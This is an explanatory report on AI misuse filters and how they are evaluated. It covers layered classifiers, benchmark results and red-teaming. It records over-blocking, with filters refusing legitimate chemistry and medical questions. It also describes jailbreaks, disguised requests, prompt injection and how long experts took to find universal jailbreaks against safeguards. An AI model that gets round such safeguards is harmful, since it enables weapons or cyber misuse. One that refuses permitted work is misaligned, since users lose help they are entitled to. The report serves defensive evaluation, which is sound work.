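The 0.05% refusal rate, or one in 2,000 queries, comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a filter scores real conversations without acting on them. The true false-positive rate could be lower, because some of the flagged queries may have deserved refusal. But it is probably much higher for some professions, such as chemists, because Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

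### OpenAI's monitors and general-purpose models as filters

OpenAI's two-step scan also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, the safety reasoner. But its first classifier looks for a guarded topic, while Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm. An attacker probably finds it harder to hide the subject of a conversation than its purpose, so a topic check should miss less, though it also sends more legitimate traffic to the safety reasoner.

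OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company applies these monitors to a family of three models. OpenAI trains separate activation classifiers for the two more capable models, Sol and Terra. Luna, the cheapest, has only the two-stage scan. The activation classifiers only pause the text for a second check, so a false alarm may cause no more than a short wait.

OpenAI tested the two-stage scan on a deliberately difficult set of real and synthetic cases. It caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't give the false-positive rate or say how much compute the scan uses, so readers can't tell whether its monitors are better than Anthropic's or just stricter. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI concedes that they can get in the way of harmless work.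 Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI says that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's tool use comes at "significant compute cost", but gives no number.

Instead of training a special classifier, a developer can ask a general-purpose model whether a text is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum says that such prompted classifiers are relatively easy to set up and adjust, and that a developer can build one from an open-weight model. However, each text checked requires additional computing and adds delay, and a smaller model may be less accurate. Ready-made classifiers such as Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard spare a developer much of the training work.

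Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One had only instructions, one reasoned in writing before deciding, and one had 32 worked examples in its prompt. All three caught fewer attacks, refused more harmless conversations and cost more than the trained classifiers did. The cost comparison favours the trained classifiers because they used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. The result also shows that a small model with the right training can beat a larger one with good instructions, at least on the policy it learned. OpenAI's safety reasoner combines the two approaches, as it is trained for the task and also writes out its reasoning.

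### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests, and that either one can block a request alone. If their errors are independent, both miss the same request in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. If they fail on exactly the same requests, both miss 5%, or one in 20, and the second filter adds nothing. The general rule is

share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses.

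The last term is the one that matters, and a developer can measure it only by testing B on what got past A.

Shared training data makes that term larger. If the constitution leaves out a dangerous topic, every classifier trained on it has the same blind spot. The same happens if the model that writes the examples never produces a certain style of request, or if both classifiers start from the same base model. Attackers make the problem worse because they keep changing a request until it passes every layer, which means they are searching for cases where the errors coincide.

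OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 allow a rough check of whether prompt and answer monitors make independent errors. In cybersecurity, the monitors caught 74.9% of cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the answer. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.251 × 0.202, or about 5% of cases, and together they would catch 95%. OpenAI reports 80.6% overall, only 0.8 percentage points more than checking the answer alone. In biology, the two checks caught 87.7% and 89.7%, which would give almost 99% with independent errors, but OpenAI reports 94.8% overall. If "overall" counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the errors overlap a good deal in biology and almost completely in cybersecurity. This overlap is unsurprising because the same kind of monitor judges both the prompt and the answer.

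A developer can reduce the overlap by making the layers different, which is why OpenAI trains refusals separately from its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the rankings of jailbreak attempts by a probe and a separate classifier were less similar than those by two separate classifiers, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Presumably it helps that the probe works on activations and the classifier on text.

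Sharma and colleagues also tested successive layers of safeguards by replaying a sample of their red-teaming prompts against different combinations. About 14% of the prompts succeeded against refusal training alone, 2% after the team added an input classifier, and 0.5% after it added an output classifier. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the successful prompts that the input classifier had let through. This is useful, but much less than the 95% that a classifier with a 95% detection rate would stop if its misses were independent of the input classifier's.

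In a cascade, the second classifier reads only what the first has flagged, so anything the first stage misses gets through. Two stages that each miss 5% of harmful requests will together miss 9.75% if their errors are independent, and 5% if they miss the same requests. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of their two-stage cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. A cascade saves money and reduces false alarms. By contrast, when either filter can block a request alone, two filters that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests may together flag almost 0.2%.

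Developers also hope that a filter's effect multiplies across the steps of an attack. Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half as detailed one. Based on their best red-teamer's results, they assume that the filtered system gives full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing 50 steps is 0.77⁵⁰, about two in a million, compared with 0.95⁵⁰, about 8%, without the filter.

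This calculation is meant as an illustration, and it relies on the steps being independent just as heavily as the earlier calculation relies on the two filters being independent. A universal jailbreak that works on one step will probably work on the next 49. Attackers can also ask again when a step goes wrong.

### What a filter cannot see

Even a filter with no classification errors would miss some misuse, because the text doesn't always reveal the user's intent. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same request, the filter gives both the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

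In cybersecurity, whether a request is allowed often depends on facts outside the conversation. OpenAI lets ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in code and debug it, but it prohibits linking several exploits to attack other people's live systems. A user may say that the target server belongs to their company. The filter can check whether the story is consistent, but it cannot find out who owns the server.

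A task split into small parts is also hard to catch because an exchange classifier reads only one conversation, and an attacker can spread a project over many. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompted classifiers are prone to fail when someone divides a harmful task into harmless-looking steps or distributes it across accounts. Trained classifiers have the same limitation if they judge each conversation separately.

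Developers try to fill this gap by combining evidence over time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports testing it on self-harm and violence. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier for each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole business. These measures help when a suspicious history belongs to a single account. If someone spreads their activity across five accounts, each history is short, and the developer must first discover that the accounts belong together.

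Filters have the most difficulty preventing harm from answers that were each right to give. A person might collect ordinary explanations of laboratory technique, equipment and safety rules, then combine them outside the system for a purpose they never reveal in any conversation. A filter that blocked all such answers would block much of chemistry and biology for everyone. Monitoring past conversations reduces privacy and can help only if the person asked enough of the questions in one place.

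## How are filters benchmarked, and what do the scores show?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published figures for their filters are hard to compare because each company chose its own test items and definition of harm. A benchmark removes this difference by running every filter on the same items. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O* (June 2026, revised November 2026), which they believe is the broadest public comparison so far. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work, and none of the three sells filters. Another comparison, the AI Guardrails Index, is less independent because it comes from a company whose own products top most of its categories.

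### Four measures

The detection rate and the false-positive rate describe how well a filter sorts texts. Whether it is practical for a developer to run the filter on every request depends on its delay (the time it takes to judge one text) and its cost, usually given per 1,000 texts.

A useless filter can score perfectly on any one of these measures. A filter that blocks everything has a 100% detection rate, and one that blocks nothing has no false positives and can be instant and free. Google's ShieldGemma 2B came fairly close to blocking nothing in BELLS-O. It missed 82% of the harmful requests, though it flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, took 0.03 seconds per request and cost about two cents per thousand requests.

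A combined score hides such faults. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark of filters that handle several media, OmniGuard-7B scored 86.0 overall, the highest of the specially trained filters, but only 67.1 on safety. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model, scored 87.2 on safety.

Many benchmarks report F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

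F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Two filters can have the same F1, about 81%, when one has 95% precision but misses 30% of harmful items and the other catches 95% of harmful items but is wrong in 30% of its flags. *TRACE* (2026), which covers the prompts, written reasoning and answers of reasoning models, found very different balances of precision and detection among 18 filters. Precision also depends on the share of test items that are harmful, so precision measured on a test set does not carry over to real traffic.

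### How Waibl and colleagues built the test

The 11 harm categories include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attack, manipulation, self-harm and hate speech. For each category, Waibl and colleagues collected 100 harmful requests, and they added 300 harmless ones. In most categories, they wrote 30 of the harmful requests by hand, took 40 from published datasets and had an uncensored language model write the other 30. Two of the researchers approved every request.

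A second set tests output filters with 1,300 pairs of a request and an answer. The uncensored model wrote all the answers. The team read all 300 harmless pairs but only 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones, and did not check whether the harmful instructions would work. The set therefore measures whether a filter recognises an answer that looks dangerous, but not whether it can tell a working weapon recipe from nonsense.

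To create disguised requests, the team applied 13 known jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, which produced 6,406 prompts. They added 9,069 prompts from an existing attack tool and two public collections of jailbreaks. A harmless request disguised with a jailbreak still counts as harmless, because the label depends on what the user wants, not on how the request looks.

The systems are either specialised filters, which were trained for this work, or general models, such as GPT-5.2, which were given a short instruction to answer 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one.

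### Scores on direct and disguised requests

These are some of the results for input filtering:

| System | Kind | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Delay | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct requests** | | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | general | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
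| Llama Guard 4 | specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| **Disguised requests** | | | | | |
| Lakera Guard | specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | general | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |
| PIGuard | specialised | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |

On direct harmful content, the best specialised filters and the best general models detected 93–96% of harmful requests and answers, with no statistically significant difference between the two kinds. The typical specialised filter took about a fifth as long as the typical general model. Part of this gap arose because the team ran many specialised filters on rented processors and left network time out of their measured delays. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialised ones were about three times as fast.

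The cost of a filter depends more on how a developer runs it than on its type. Qwen3Guard cost 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it handled them one at a time, and less than half a cent when it handled them in large batches on a cheaper processor. Most of these requests are short, so filtering the long conversations and documents common in real traffic will cost more.

A filter's overall score can hide a gap in CBRN or cyber, the two categories of most concern before a release. In a single run, Microsoft's Azure text filter caught 53% of harmful requests overall but only 7 of the 100 cyber requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 77% of the CBRN requests. Qwen3Guard caught all 100 CBRN requests and 99 of the 100 cyber ones. The weaker filters missed requests that state their purpose openly. A careful attacker would avoid doing that, so Qwen3Guard's high scores may not hold against one.

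Scores also depend on the instruction a model is given. Waibl and colleagues gave every general model the same short instruction. With a longer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the direct requests rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. Using the same instruction for every model is fair in one sense, but the short one understates what Claude can do.

Dedicated jailbreak detectors did badly on disguised requests. All five wrongly flagged more than 25% of the harmless ones on average. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but among prompts from the attack tool it flagged 98.8% of the harmful ones and 95.9% of the harmless ones, which is hardly better than flagging everything. Waibl and colleagues conclude that these detectors react to the form of an attack rather than its aim.

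The 25% figure should be read with some caution. Two of the five detectors, both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, exceed it only because of the attack tool's prompts, whose harmless versions all wrap the same sentence. Some developers may also want to flag a disguised request whatever it asks for, since the disguise itself is suspicious, but many honest users write role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of the plain harmless requests, which is too many for automatic blocking.

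General models gave a better balance, with a median false-positive rate of 14.2% on disguised harmless requests. Newer or larger models within a family mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. GPT-5.4 had a lower false-positive rate than GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%) but also a lower detection rate (86.4% against 90.5%). A developer can't assume its newest model will be its best filter. One of the 13 techniques got more than half of its harmful requests past 17 of the 19 systems.

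### Why an earlier benchmark favoured general models

An earlier paper from the same project, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), ranked six general models above all five specialised filters on a combined score. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best specialised filter, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and itself relied on GPT-3.5. Protect AI's LLM Guard caught no direct harmful requests in nine of 11 categories. The title refers to the idea that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones.

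The choice of filters explains much of the change. Some of the five were good at spotting known jailbreak patterns, but Mariaccia and colleagues also tested them on direct requests, whereas Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task. The 2025 team had also picked filters that another benchmark, GuardBench, had not covered, which left out some strong ones. WildGuard, for instance, a 2024 filter, detected 92.5% of direct harmful requests in BELLS-O with 0.3% false positives. A wider selection in 2025 would probably have shown a smaller gap.

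Newer filters such as Qwen3Guard then closed the gap, but there is little sign that the older ones caught up. Llama Guard 4 averaged about 63% across the categories of the 2025 test and 70% in BELLS-O, but the two tests used different requests. BELLS-O may also be easier for specialised filters because it leaves out borderline requests, which the 2025 test included.

General models remain ahead on jailbreaks, so part of the 2025 finding still holds. But they fall behind on prompt injection, in which someone plants text meant to override a model's instructions. PIGuard caught 92.1% of these attacks with 0.3% false positives, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the general models, because their instruction was about harm, not injection.

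Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than 50%. A separate check can therefore be useful even when the model doing the checking is no better than the one answering.

### Ten harmful requests in a million

The direct-request test contains nearly four harmful requests for every harmless one. Real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful and that a developer uses gpt-oss-120b as its input filter, with the 93.5% detection rate and 0.3% false-positive rate from BELLS-O:

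- true flags: 10 × 0.935 ≈ 9
- false flags: 999,990 × 0.003 ≈ 3,000

Only about one in 320 of the filter's flags is correct, compared with about 99.9% of its flags in the benchmark, where it had the same error rates.

The estimate of 3,000 false flags per million requests is uncertain because the 0.3% false-positive rate behind it comes from one flagged request out of 300. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 1.9%, or about 1,000 to 19,000 false flags per million. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the same 300 requests, but that result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.3%.

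For half of its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 107,000 harmless requests. If a test of *n* harmless requests produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that a filter meets this standard would therefore take about 320,000 harmless requests without a single error. A set of 300 can expose a bad filter but is too small to show that one meets the standard. This is why developers also measure refusals on real traffic. Anthropic's published rate of 0.05% would still mean about 500 refusals per million requests, most of them presumably false alarms if harmful requests are as rare as in this example.

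These numbers may be acceptable for automatic blocking. The filter stops nine of the ten harmful requests and refuses about one in 330 harmless requests, but those refusals will fall mostly on people who work with dangerous subjects.

Human review of every flag is much harder to justify. Reviewing about 3,000 flags at five minutes each would take 250 hours and find nine harmful requests. Banning accounts after one flag would be worse, because it would ban more than 300 innocent users for each guilty one.

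A developer can make review practical by running a second, more careful check on the flagged requests. If this check keeps 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, a reviewer gets about 8 true flags and 30 false ones, or roughly three hours of reading. The 1% is optimistic because two filters tend to make some of the same errors. Several flags on one account on different days are stronger evidence than a single flag.

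### Test data that favour one filter

When Waibl and colleagues first ran their benchmark, a small Mistral model called Ministral 3B scored far higher than the others, with a detection rate of about 97%. This was suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic requests. Language models leave statistical patterns in their text, and a related model may detect those patterns instead of the harm.

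The team had a model from outside the test rewrite all 380 synthetic requests. Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed materially. Since only about a third of the harmful requests had been rewritten, Ministral's detection rate on those must have fallen by around nine percentage points. After the rewrite, the synthetic requests were still slightly easier than the others for most systems, but the gap was no larger for Mistral's.

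The correction is less certain for the output test, where Ministral now has the highest detection rate (96.1%, with 6.9% false positives). All the answers in that set are synthetic, so the team could not compare them with human-written ones. Ministral may simply be good at this task, but its first place is less reliable than its score on requests.

A filter can also score higher if it was trained on the test items or similar ones. Published datasets supply about 40% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O, and filter developers can train on those datasets too. *Safety-Flag* (2026) separates out the test data that have a documented overlap with a filter's training. On the remaining data, four dedicated filters were still better calibrated than general models. The gap between stated confidence and how often the filter was right averaged 0.13 for the dedicated filters and 0.205 for the general models.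 The dedicated filters also raised fewer false alarms, but they could miss more harm outside the areas their developers had documented. A low false-alarm rate may therefore mean only that a filter checks for fewer kinds of harm.

### Borderline requests and over-blocking

Leaving out borderline content makes a benchmark's labels more reliable, since reviewers can agree on them. It also removes the cases that force a trade-off between missing harm and refusing honest users. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a middle label, "controversial". Waibl and colleagues counted this label as harmful, and the filter detected 94.9% of the harmful requests. It would have detected 82.3% if they had counted the label as safe. The stricter setting caused no false positives in their test, but it probably would in a hospital or a virology laboratory.

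Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as medical and legal questions, in their tests of filters. Microsoft's Azure filter got a perfect F1 of 1.000 on one such set but 0.010 on a set of attacks, so the perfect score mostly shows how little it flagged. Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 0.922 on the same attacks but only 0.112 on a popular collection of ordinary ChatGPT prompts. If all the prompts in that collection count as harmless, Bedrock flagged about 94% of them.

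Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, to reason before it decided raised its score on those attacks from 0.925 to 0.983 but lowered it from 0.963 to 0.821 on the harmless prompts that look harmful. It also tripled the model's average delay on harmless prompts, to 1.8 seconds.

Kumar and colleagues infer that any gain in safety must reduce usefulness or speed. This is true when adjusting the threshold of a single filter, but their results don't show that it is true across all filters. Qwen3Guard beats Llama Guard 4 on detection, false positives and delay, at least on direct requests. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells filters, and its product is among those they single out as well balanced.

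### Specialist language

Some harmful requests look harmless to people without specialist training. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so a request for ways to hide large haircuts is a request for help with deception. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 2,275 such requests and harmless counterparts from finance, medicine and law.

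OpenAI's moderation tool scored an F1 of 0.5% on the prompts, although it had scored 79.0% on an older general benchmark. Its categories may not cover this kind of harm. WildGuard scored 84.4%. The team's own filter, also called ExpGuard, scored 93.3%, but only 85.3% when trained without the specialist examples, so nearly all of its lead over WildGuard comes from those examples.

The lead may be partly an artefact, because the same process generated the training and test items, and GPT-4o wrote the prompts. Waibl and colleagues found the same kind of risk with Mistral. Experts checked only the finance labels, and those experts were the paper's own authors with banking experience.

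Choi and colleagues also found that some filters caught more of the specialist requests after a jailbreak technique had disguised them. They attribute this to the filters missing the harm in the plain request but detecting the signs of an attack, which fits the behaviour of the jailbreak detectors in BELLS-O. The three fields don't include biology or cybersecurity, but jargon is likely to cause similar problems there.

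### Fixed items and the developers' own filters

A benchmark runs every filter on the same items and records the first response. A real attacker who sees a refusal tries something else, so a 95% detection rate on fixed items does not mean that 95% of attackers fail. Waibl and colleagues left out attacks optimised by a program against a particular model, because they wanted items that were fair to all systems. Only tests by adaptive attackers can fill that gap. The benchmark also did not cover multi-turn conversations, agents or real traffic.

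The comparison also leaves out the filters that matter most for a frontier release. Anthropic does not offer its Constitutional Classifiers as a separate product, so outsiders can't test them in the same way. They appear only indirectly. When Anthropic's own safeguards blocked a test prompt sent to Claude, Waibl and colleagues counted the block as a verdict that the prompt was harmful. OpenAI's free moderation tool is in the benchmark and detected 74.1% of direct requests, but it is a different product from the monitors that guard GPT-6 Astra, so its score doesn't measure their performance. In 2025 Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the large developers' in-house systems and reported that no general public evaluation of them existed.

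SecureBio's test of the safeguarded GPT-6 Astra comes closer, because it covered the system that customers would use, in a field where mistakes are dangerous. Astra's error rates were higher than those of the best filters in BELLS-O, probably more because the questions were harder than because the safeguards were weaker. But SecureBio tested refusal training and filters together on one developer's model, so the result can't show how well the filters work alone or whether a competitor's are better.

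## How are filters red-teamed, and when has enough been done?

Red-teaming tests a filter against attackers who adapt to it, which a benchmark does not. Its results are harder to interpret than a detection rate because they depend on who tried, for how long and for what reward. If nobody gets through, the filter may be strong, or the testers may have given up too early.

### What to settle before anyone attacks

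The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, published a five-step process for this work in February 2025. Under UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, including whatever will keep them effective over time. Next it collects evidence, which outsiders should review or help produce. The developer also plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear after release. Finally, it explains in writing why the evidence and the plan meet the original requirement.

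The five steps don't fix an amount of red-teaming, so how much is enough depends on the requirement, and if the requirement is vague, the question can't be answered. For the safeguards it introduced in 2025, Anthropic required measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but "persistent" could mean a weekend or a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a specific attacker, a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The red team should have at least the same resources and know how the safeguards work.

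Specialists in the threat then write a set of forbidden questions that cover the attacker's route from start to finish. The set has to stay fixed, because otherwise the testers will drift towards questions the filter misses. The developer also has to keep the red team's attempts out of the filter's general training, or the filter may learn these testers' habits and look stronger than it is.

Grading matters because a model that complies may still give a useless answer. Sharma and colleagues had a language model list the technical details that a full answer to each question would contain. A grader counted how many appeared in the answer the red-teamer obtained and compared the score with that of an answer from a model without safeguards. This is much better than recording whether the model refused, though it checks for expected details, not whether the procedure would work. Jailbreaks often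 make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

Testers need an incentive to succeed, usually a cash prize that rises with the number of questions answered. Clymer and colleagues add that testers should have no stake in the developer, such as shares, and should be penalized whenever a real user would have lost an account.

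Developers describe the rule for when to stop testing less than any other part of red-teaming. A sensible rule requires well more effort, both in total and per person, than the attacker the filter is meant to stop could put in. It also restarts the count of effort whenever the developer changes the filter, so that the last round covers the version customers will use.

### Anthropic's red-teaming programmes

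For its first large exercise, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and cautiously reported "over 3,000". Nobody got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. When the team required roughly full detail, nobody got answers to more than six.

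But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result applies to a filter that no company would ship. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week as a public challenge, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

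The follow-up by Cunningham and colleagues also used eight questions, this time across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a serious weakness if the attack got the system to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The team reports the number of weaknesses per query because some systems were tested more than others.

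| System | Queries from red-teamers | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 queries | Time to find, as reported by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 27 hours on average for the four universal jailbreaks |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 100 hours for the one universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 33 hours on average for all five |

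"Universal" in the table means the attack got answers to all eight questions at half detail. The improvement from the first row to the second is less certain than it looks because it rests on two events. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour about a quarter of the time. The team also changed the questions and the rewards when it tested the cascade.

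The final system, with its probe, did best of the four. In its 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers found serious weaknesses at the lowest rate and took the longest to find the first. No red-teamer got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

The cascade had also passed that last test, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty's results would not have revealed this. A developer that relies on a bounty alone learns only what its participants can do, and they may not include the most capable attackers.

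### How long UK AISI's experts need

UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes on the earlier system to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked across requests about biological misuse. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. By the end of 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

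The gains were uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's results, Davies describes one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models are not more resistant to attack by default. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, scores on a standard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

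In 2026, published results focused more on cyber attacks, where safeguards had been weaker. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version, so the exercise gave little evidence about the system customers would use.

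The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better on this measure. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as developing exploits, and they did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks reported to it before release, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

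Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the June 2026 launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. But this is the developer's own claim, made during a dispute over the model, and the total doesn't show how long UK AISI's experts had. Some of the resistance also came from false alarms, because Anthropic set the cyber filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless.

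These times shouldn't be read as a trend, because seven hours for biology in 2025 and six hours for cyber in 2026 measure different defences, and the testers improve as well. Hours of expert time may also be going out of date as a measure. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does most of the searching, expert hours are a poor guide to what an attacker with a computing budget could do. The number of queries, the cost of running them and the number of accounts banned along the way would be more informative, and developers could already record all of them.

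### What 300 failures prove

The 3/*n* limit for false alarms also applies to failed attacks, provided that every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* and that attempts are independent. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean result counts strongly against any *p* that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely, so the upper limit with 95% confidence is the solution of

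(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 failures the success rate per attempt is below about 1%, and after 3,000 it is below about 0.1%.

Even when the assumptions hold, a low limit on the success rate is less reassuring if many people will try to get past the filter. If 10,000 people of the same ability try after release, a success rate at the 1% limit would mean about 100 successes. Even if the true rate is only 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, the chance that at least one person succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If anyone who succeeds posts the method online, the others no longer have to find it themselves.

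The assumptions usually fail in ways that favour the attacker. People learn from refusals, so a tester's hundredth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first. The limit therefore describes the average attempt in the test rather than the next one. Testers also share methods. If three hundred people all try the same well-known tricks, they have made closer to a dozen independent attempts, for which 3/*n* is 25%. Adding more testers also doesn't make up for giving each of them too little time. The one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours, so that system would presumably have passed if every tester had stopped at 50.

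Anthropic's figures show how far wrong the formula can go. Counting each of the first programme's 3,000 hours as one attempt gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the chance of success per hour, or an average of at least 1,000 hours of work per universal jailbreak. When red-teamers later attacked the rebuilt first-generation filter, the four who succeeded needed 27 hours on average. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the 27-hour average leaves out everyone who failed, and the rebuilt filter was set to refuse far fewer harmless requests. But a developer that had counted on attackers giving up after a few hundred hours, before they found a jailbreak, would have been badly mistaken.

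A red-teaming exercise that finds no way past the filters is still useful, because it shows that the easy, well-known attacks most people would try are unlikely to work.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

Hours of red-teaming effort don't measure how much harm a system will cause. Clymer and five colleagues, three of the six from UK AISI, tried to connect effort to harm in a safety case for a hypothetical developer. The developer has to show that its assistant adds less expected harm per year than a set threshold, measured in deaths or money, for example. The case covers only one route to harm and one kind of attacker, a novice with less than $30,000. Experts must first judge that the assistant couldn't add serious risk in any other way.

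The developer next runs a red-team exercise and draws a curve for each tester, relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of forbidden requests answered. Each answer counts from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). Real account bans would interrupt the testing, so testers keep their accounts and receive a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines the size of the penalty. The developer then combines the curves into *E*(*r*), the total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, and treats it as a range because attackers differ.

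The other inputs come from specialists and capability evaluations:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying
- *p*(*t*), the probability that an attempt succeeds after time *t*
- *Q*, the number of requests a novice would make per day to an assistant without safeguards

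The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* with no assistant, with an unprotected one and with the protected one. Only *p*(*t*) changes. (The published formula for the case without an assistant contains the curve for the unprotected one, evidently by mistake.) To get the curve for the protected assistant, the developer moves each point on the unprotected curve to the right by the evasion time:

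*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker ends up with the same help and the same chance of success, only later. The result that matters is the uplift, which is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

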